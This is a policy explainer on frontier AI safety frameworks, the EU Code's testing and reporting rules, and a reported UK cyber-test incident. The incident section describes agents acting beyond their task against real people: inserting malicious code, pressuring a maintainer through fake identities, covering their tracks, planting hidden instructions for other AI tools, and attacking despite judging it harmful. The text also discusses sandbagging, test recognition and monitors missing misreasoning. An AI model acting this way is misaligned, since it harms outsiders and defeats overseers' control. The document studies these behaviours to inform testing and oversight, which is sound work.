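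One remedy is to pay an outsider to check whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission them. Six companies have now agreed to hire auditors who could do similar work, but under the accord the auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are effective rather than whether it has kept to its published thresholds.

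### A first draft of the law, or a way to avoid it

Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that the pledges helped legislators. Companies wrote their own safety frameworks and promised governments at Seoul that they would publish them, and these frameworks later became legal requirements. By the end of 2024, the second draft of the EU's code already included a commitment to adopt a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, and the thresholds reappeared in the final code as risk tiers. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Without working examples to copy, legislators would probably have taken longer to design such a system.

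Some of the companies now want to go further. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release, and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law". It adds that governments can build on standards and practices already emerging in the industry. The White House accord also suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

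A pledge can also take the place of a law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. On the day he signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

Companies may also rewrite their promises once these become inconvenient. Under the Seoul text, their approaches "may evolve", provided that they announce the change and give their reasons. A company could raise a threshold a week before its new model was due to cross it, publish an explanation and still comply. Commercial pressure makes this more likely, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers to rivals that release theirs.

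But banning changes would be worse, because frameworks need to keep up with the technology. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model, and thresholds written for a chatbot of that period would be a poor guide to agents that can break into other companies' networks. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind titled a 2025 post about its framework "Strengthening Our Frontier Safety Framework". The main problem is that the vague wording Stelling and colleagues found makes it difficult for anyone outside the company to tell a necessary update from a convenient one.

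OpenAI's recent record partly supports both sides. On 28 September 2026, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which suggests that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost when no law requires it. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

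Turning the pledges into law has only partly solved the problem, because under both California and EU law each company still writes its own framework, including the level of risk at which it promises to act.

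## How the EU code specifies safety tests

The EU Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but it sets out in detail the steps they must take first. CSET called the Code the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The European Commission's official text contains ten commitments. Commitments 1 to 4 cover the risk assessment, and Commitment 7 covers the report that a developer sends to the AI Office.

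### The steps of a full assessment

Under Commitment 1, a signatory first writes a safety framework, much as companies promised to do at Seoul. The company divides each major risk into tiers of capability, such as "can break into a small firm's network without help", and describes the safeguards a model will need at each tier. It also estimates when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It reviews the framework at least once a year and records any failures to follow it.

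The company then takes each model through the same steps (Commitments 2 to 4):

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Write scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm.
3. Analyse each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
4. Compare the results with the company's own tiers, allowing for a safety margin, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
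5. Proceed if it is. If not, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and begin again.

To identify risks, the company draws up its own list from broad categories such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. Whatever that list contains, every signatory must also assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: a model could make such weapons much easier to build or use, or make an attack far more damaging
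- loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: a model could enable large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: people could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Three of these four also appear in some form in the G7 Code, but organisations consider them only "as appropriate". A signatory to the EU code cannot skip any of the four, even if it thinks the danger is remote.

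The scenarios determine what the testers look for. A company worried about cyber offence might imagine a small criminal group using the company's model to break into a hospital network and demand a ransom. The testers would then need to test whether the model can find flaws in hospital software, write code that exploits them and move through the network unnoticed. They would also need to work with the tools and skills such a group would have. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

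Testers can choose among many methods, including question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and studies that compare people with and without access to the model. They must also do some open-ended testing, exploring the model without a fixed task to look for unexpected behaviour. The company combines the results with information that does not depend on the model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and forecasts of technical progress.

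The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be. It may express the estimate in numbers, such as a percentage chance of a certain amount of damage, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Two companies can therefore both complete this step with estimates that aren't comparable.

For the four compulsory risks, the company must base its decision on measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The safety margin allows for the possibility that the model may improve after the tests, that the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and that users may find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no minimum.

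Signatories promise to release a model, or continue developing or using it, only if they judge its risks acceptable. A company that gets a dangerous result during training should therefore stop the work until it has dealt with the problem.

### When lighter tests are enough

A company must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. Its most capable models on the market also need a new assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company does not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

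At other times, lighter tests are enough, which can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's quality standard. The company chooses the trigger points for these tests and justifies them in its framework. It might run a short set of hacking exercises every month during training, or each time it gives more employees access to the model. If the results are worrying, it should widen the assessment or start a full one.

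Under this schedule, the first fixed deadline for a full assessment is the day the model goes on the market. Before then, a company may train the model and use it internally for months with only lighter tests, and a breakout can happen during that time.

### What makes a test good enough

The tests in a full assessment must show "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Appendix 3 adds a requirement on elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities. The failed tests described below are hypothetical examples.

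A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the conditions in which the testers ran it. Suppose a developer gives its model ten hacking exercises and the model solves four. With so few exercises, the model's true success rate could be from about 12% to 74%. If the developer's tier begins at 60%, the developer cannot tell whether the model has reached that tier. Even a larger test could give an inaccurate result if the answers had appeared in the training data, because the model might be recalling solutions instead of working them out. The Code suggests large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of the outputs.

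A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to what the model will do outside the test. A developer might measure manipulation by paying volunteers to chat about breakfast for five minutes with a model they have been told is an AI. If few change their minds, the developer still learns little about the risk of manipulation in long conversations about important subjects with people who may not know they are talking to an AI. Developers can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

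Reproducibility means other researchers can repeat the test and get consistent results. Suppose three biologists grade a model's answers about laboratory work without writing down their criteria, and pass 55% of the answers. Another team repeats the exercise and passes 30%. Without the original criteria, nobody can tell whether the model changed or the second team was stricter. A developer can avoid this by giving the AI Office its test data, code and methods, or by having outsiders repeat the work.

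Elicitation matters because a model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves an exercise in 20% of attempts. A developer that allows only one attempt under-elicits the model, which will usually fail. An attacker who can try five times has a 67% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

At a minimum, the testers must match the skills and resources of the attackers in the scenario, and give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in real use. They can adjust how much computing power it has, improve the software around it, rewrite the instructions or fine-tune it. They should also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately performs badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published practices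 of eight developers with this requirement. These practices included flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests, and CBRN tests that gave a model five attempts.

Refusals make test results hard to interpret. A model that declines to write malicious code may be unable to write it, or may only be following its training, which an attacker may be able to overcome. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could do whatever it declined to do. This can overstate a model's abilities, but it avoids the more dangerous mistake of overlooking an ability.

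The Code also requires developers to give their testers enough time and resources. It suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Testers should have engineering support too, partly to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a model's score.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model called Heron. The developer's main cyber scenario is a criminal group attacking hospitals, so its testers build 200 hacking exercises on simulated hospital networks.

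In its framework, the developer sets its next cyber tier at 60% of exercises solved. It may release a model at that tier only with strong safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests and identity checks for security professionals who need an exception. Its safety margin is 10 percentage points, so it requires the same safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more. It also accepts no more than a 2% chance per year that a model will contribute to an attack costing over €100 million.

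The testers begin with the version the developer plans to sell and allow one attempt at each exercise. Heron solves 84 of the 200, or 42%, and refuses to try another 30. The developer estimates a 0.5% to 1% chance per year of a €100 million attack. The score is eight percentage points below the threshold and the estimate is under the limit, so the developer could release Heron with ordinary safeguards.

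The criminals in the scenario would keep trying after one refusal or one failed attempt, so the testers repeat the exercises with a version of Heron trained not to refuse. They then give that version better hacking software and up to five attempts.

| How the testers ran the exercises | Solved | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version for sale, one attempt | 84 of 200 | 42% | Release with ordinary safeguards |
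| Version that does not refuse, one attempt | 108 of 200 | 54% | Within the safety margin, so add strong safeguards |
| Version that does not refuse, better tools, five attempts | 142 of 200 | 71% | Above the tier, so add strong safeguards |

With a score of 54%, Heron falls just short of the tier, but small testing errors could hide that it has reached it. At 71%, it has clearly reached the tier, and the developer raises its estimate of the annual probability of a €100 million attack to between 4% and 8%. If the testers had stopped at 42%, the developer would have released a model that could solve most of the exercises for a determined attacker, and would have documented the risk as acceptable.

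The developer adds the filters and identity checks and asks its testers to get around them. They succeed in only 36 exercises, or 18%, and the estimate falls below 1%. Heron still belongs in the higher tier because its underlying abilities have not changed, but the developer can judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. If the testers had defeated the filters easily, the developer would have had to hold the model back and try again.

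The choice of margin can matter as much as the choice of test. With a margin of five points instead of ten, Heron would have passed at 54%. Even a ten-point margin is small, because chance alone can move a score on 200 exercises by about seven points in either direction, which leaves little room for missed abilities or later improvements. How refusals are counted also matters. If the developer had followed OpenAI's approach and counted the 30 refusals as successes, Heron's first score would have been 57%, and with the margin the developer would have found the problem immediately.

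### What the developer sends to the AI Office

The developer presents its evidence in a Safety and Security Model Report, which contains:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, the safety margins it used, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold
- all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, and how the testers elicited and scored the model
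- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from independent external evaluators, or the reason why none took part
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The samples let officials read what a model did instead of relying on the company's summary, and random selection stops the company from choosing the most flattering examples. But if a model does something alarming in 2% of its runs, there is only about a 10% chance that five random samples will include a case. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring the company to provide any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for more samples.

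The company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full version may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so officials may first read the evidence on the day customers begin to use the model, or several weeks later. The report they receive does not have the cuts that a company makes for the public, though national security law may require redactions. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

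A developer must update the report when something materially undermines its case for the model's safety. Examples include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, a better test method that casts doubt on the original results, and a material change in what the model can do. If the developer of Heron wanted to give customers a version with new hacking tools, it would have to repeat the assessment and update the report before releasing it. If a change is unplanned, the developer only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to share the new report.

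An updated report on a company's most capable models on the market is due at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of models that they have already assessed. To spare them from repeating work, the Code lets them treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one, called the safe reference model. Developers judge this separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify on cyber offence but not on biological weapons.

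The new model must meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. A small version of Heron that solved 35% of the hacking exercises would probably qualify, but it might not if its filters were weaker.

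For a risk on which a model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange independent external evaluations before release or give outside evaluators access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The developer must still identify the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and send the AI Office a report.

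The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model can serve as one if it has completed a full assessment or if it was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. A model that qualifies by date may never have gone through the Code's tests. The company must know the model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but a lack of known problems is weaker evidence of safety than a completed assessment.

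The wording also leaves open whether a model that used the exemption can itself become a reference model. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up to a significant one without outside evaluation. A company whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### A fixed process with limits set by the company

Suppose another developer gave its model the same 200 exercises as Heron and got the same 71%. If it had set its tier at 80% with a five-point margin, it could release the model with ordinary safeguards. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, but the Code contains no number that would show the choice was wrong.

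The main argument for this design is that test methods age quickly. The European Commission acknowledges that the speed of AI development makes it hard to write a code that lasts, and plans to review the text at least every two years. A list of hacking exercises written in July 2025 might reveal little about a model released at the end of 2026. The Code instead requires tests that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as research and technology beyond accepted best practice. Signatories must therefore use better methods as they are developed, without waiting for officials to revise the text.

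Tests become outdated, which is a good reason to leave the choice of test open but a weaker reason to let companies choose the limit. A rule that no model may create more than a certain chance of a billion-euro cyberattack would not become outdated when someone invented a better test. It would be hard to enforce, though, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities precisely, so a company could probably find assumptions that put its model below the limit. A tier based on test scores is easier to check, but it depends on a particular test and becomes outdated when that test does.

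Critics object that companies assess their own models. Martino Lena argues that developers disguise value judgements as technical ones, and that the Code lets them decide which judgements to disclose. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company relied mainly on the model's alignment and promised to accept no further decline in monitorability. Better tests could measure the decline but not determine how much is acceptable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office list the points at which developers make such choices and require a justification at each one. She considers it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast.

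*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, concludes that test results are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends that developers use a standard format to report how much a model helps someone working with biological agents, and that they link each capability threshold to a named response. Companies could still set their own limits, but an unusually lax one would be easier to spot.

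Even comparable reports would be of little use if their figures were wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

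The Code generally requires independent external evaluations as well as internal ones. But each company writes the risk tiers that outside evaluators test its model against, and decides whether the result is acceptable.

The AI Office is therefore the strongest check. During the first year, it treated signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Uuk reported that, by late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents.

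The office is adding technical expertise. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as a scientific adviser whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In its *Call for participants*, the Commission also invites experts to advise on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models. The office has not yet publicly rejected a company's tier or margin, so nobody knows how weak a justification must be before it objects.

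### Who accepted the tests

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the full code of practice, though the Commission's current list has 21. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model capable enough for the safety chapter to apply.

The day before Kroet's report, xAI announced that it would accept only the testing rules, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is taking the wrong approach to AI.

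The European Commission suggests that companies outside the code, such as Meta and the large Chinese developers, can justify their own methods by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they work.

Signatories can withdraw at any time. When the AI Office revises the code, it will ask them to sign the new version, so a company that objects to a stricter testing standard can refuse to sign and try to show that its own methods are adequate.

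## Who runs the tests and how tests can cause harm

Developers, government institutes, and independent evaluators, many of them small nonprofits, test frontier models. The institutes and evaluators usually depend on the developer's cooperation. A test can harm people who have nothing to do with it, as a British government institute discovered in July 2026.

### Access and its legal basis

| Tester | Access | Legal basis |
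|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every version of the model, its weights and its training records | Owns the model |
| Independent external evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Contract and, for signatories, the EU Code |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, sometimes without their usual filters | Voluntary cooperation |
| US centre within NIST | Models that developers agree to submit | Voluntary cooperation |
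| AI Office | Can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them itself | AI Act |

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also warn that its access to new models has been under threat because it cannot compel companies to share them. AISI does not present itself as a regulator, and it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

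Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also works by agreement with developers. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

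Private evaluators negotiate access with each company separately. Anthropic, for example, signed an agreement that lets the nonprofit METR examine transcripts and speak to staff about several incidents in the company's cyber tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics argue Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR, and ask why the companies do not hire established cybersecurity firms. A small evaluator that depends on a company for future access also has a reason not to offend it.

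### The EU Code's rules for outside testers

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, independent external evaluators must test a signatory's model for each systemic risk. A signatory can skip this testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

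Evaluators should get the access they need to test a model properly. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one the developer has not trained to refuse requests. It also includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Without it, testers may not notice that the model has recognised that it is being tested.

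After release, the company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to any chains of thought. It publishes its criteria for choosing these evaluators, and it may not train its models on their test runs without permission.

The company also promises not to retaliate legally or technically, such as by suing evaluators or blocking their accounts, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, from the day the company learns of the findings. Longer delays are allowed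 only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

These protections appear in the Code's rules on monitoring after release. Evaluators who test a model before release have to rely more on their contracts, even though a bad result could still stop the release at that point.

Companies have more freedom in how they treat advice from governments. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a company's framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" such input affects its decision to proceed, so a company could answer that it has no such process.

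### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have tried running the same tests in several countries to see whether their results agree. They work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

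The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and on performance in several languages. Small differences in how the teams set up a test affected the results.

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes translated prompts into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. People and an AI model judged the answers. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. However, the human and automated judges did not always agree, so some of the apparent difference may have come from the judging.

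In a third exercise, in mid-2025, the institutes moved on to testing agents, with tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored. They found that they had to read the record of an agent's steps, because the final result might not show how the agent had succeeded or failed.

If institutes struggle to get matching results when they try to run the same test, scores from companies that each design their own tests will be even harder to compare. The network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026.

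### The UK institute's incident

That month, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To learn what a capable attacker could do with them, AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

In ten of these runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

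In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and then created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to other people and left hidden instructions for their AI coding tools. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

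The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being alert.

The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They could have acted sooner if AISI had been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

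The institute also found faults in its instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the mistake was only part of the explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online. It had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

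AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not break out in the strict sense. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept them away from the institute's other systems but did not protect anyone on the internet. None of them tried to break out of it. In the incidents that METR is examining for Anthropic, by contrast, a test partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake, after telling them that they were in a simulation without access.

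This case does not look much like a publicity stunt, since AISI does not sell models and disclosed its own mistakes in its report. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether the recent incidents were stunts to show off how powerful the developers' models were.

### What the replays showed

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake.

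An agent on a long task produces more text than it can process at once, so it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue, using a simulator to produce the internet's responses. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within its task and whether it would hurt anyone.

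After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between how they judged the attack when asked and what they did during the task, though for some of them it depended on the wording of the question.

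Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, more often than any other model in the comparison. It often cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for concluding that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

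Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. In each, they recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, if not, why it stopped.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
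| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's identical score. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because an attack looked difficult, so it might go further when an attack looks easier.

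### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that the challenge was a test of their alignment. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, but attacks 20% of the time when it does not. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure an attack rate of 2%, while the rate in ordinary use could be 20%.

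Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Both figures were much higher for the later Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

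A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model treats the internet around it as fake and attacks on the assumption that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. This makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although its attacks were outside its instructions whether or not it treated the environment as real.

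The researchers nevertheless advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 had written that a real person was simulated.

All these measurements depend on what models write in their reasoning or answers. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rates may be higher.

### Securing the test environment

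AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

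Later that month, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Its central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Because the definition includes implicit limits, it can cover cases like AISI's, where the institute had not written down everything it expected the agents to avoid.

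AISI could have claimed in July to meet the G7 Code's one phrase on this subject, "secure environments", since its agents ran in isolated virtual machines. The American practices are specific enough to show what was missing:

| American practice | AISI's July test |
|---|---|
| Limit network access, with a list of approved destinations where possible, and route it through a monitored gateway | Open internet access |
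| Tell agents the scope of the task and any restrictions | No explicit limits on internet use or deception |
| Restrict communication between agents to intended channels | Agents found and used what an earlier agent had left on GitHub |
| Monitor for unexpected activity | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the fourth day |
| Be able to stop agents quickly | All runs stopped within an hour of the alert |

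The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on such monitors because their tests produce more data than people can read. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because Mythos 5's motivated, invalid reasoning made the model's actions appear justified. The agencies want companies to verify and strengthen containment before restarting a test, and to tell senior executives about the risks before they decide whether to proceed.

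The practices are still general in places. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria for incident severity, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. NIST also plans to update its wider guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Tighter controls can also make a test less informative. Under the EU Code, testers should give a model the tools an attacker would have, which for many attacks include the internet. A tester can replace the internet with a simulation, as AISI did in its replays, but the model may then detect the simulation. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is trying to keep its cyber ranges realistic by using finer controls on what agents can reach.

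## What counts as a reportable incident

In the British test of July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer rejected the code, so nobody was harmed. If a company had run that test, whether it had to tell a regulator would have depended on how the law defines an incident. Most definitions require harm that has already happened, so they usually exclude failed attacks.

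### The definitions side by side

The OECD's definitions are the broadest. Perset and Aranda (2024) set them out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* after a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Experts and officials had debated the wording for over 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The definitions give governments a common vocabulary but don't require anyone to report incidents. Each government decides which events its own rules will cover.

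The EU and California do impose duties. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", defined in Article 3(49). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, opened for consultation in September 2025, explains that definition. The guidance covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and leaves out general-purpose models. But the Act has only one definition of a serious incident, so the guidance still indicates how the Commission reads it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) uses the term "critical safety incident" and defines it.

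| Term | Text | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | OECD | An event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to (a) injury or harm to health; (b) disruption of critical infrastructure; (c) violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or (d) harm to property, communities or the environment |
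| Serious AI incident | OECD | The same, where the harm is (a) a death or serious harm to health; (b) a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; (c) a serious violation of those rights or laws; or (d) serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | OECD | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may stretch it beyond what it can handle with its own resources |
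| AI hazard | OECD | An event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" |
| Serious AI hazard | OECD | The same, where the result could be a serious AI incident or a disaster |
| Serious incident | AI Act | An "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to (a) someone's death or serious damage to their health; (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" in how critical infrastructure is managed or run; (c) a breach of EU-law duties meant to protect fundamental rights; or (d) serious harm to property or the environment |
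| Near miss | EU Code | A situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not |
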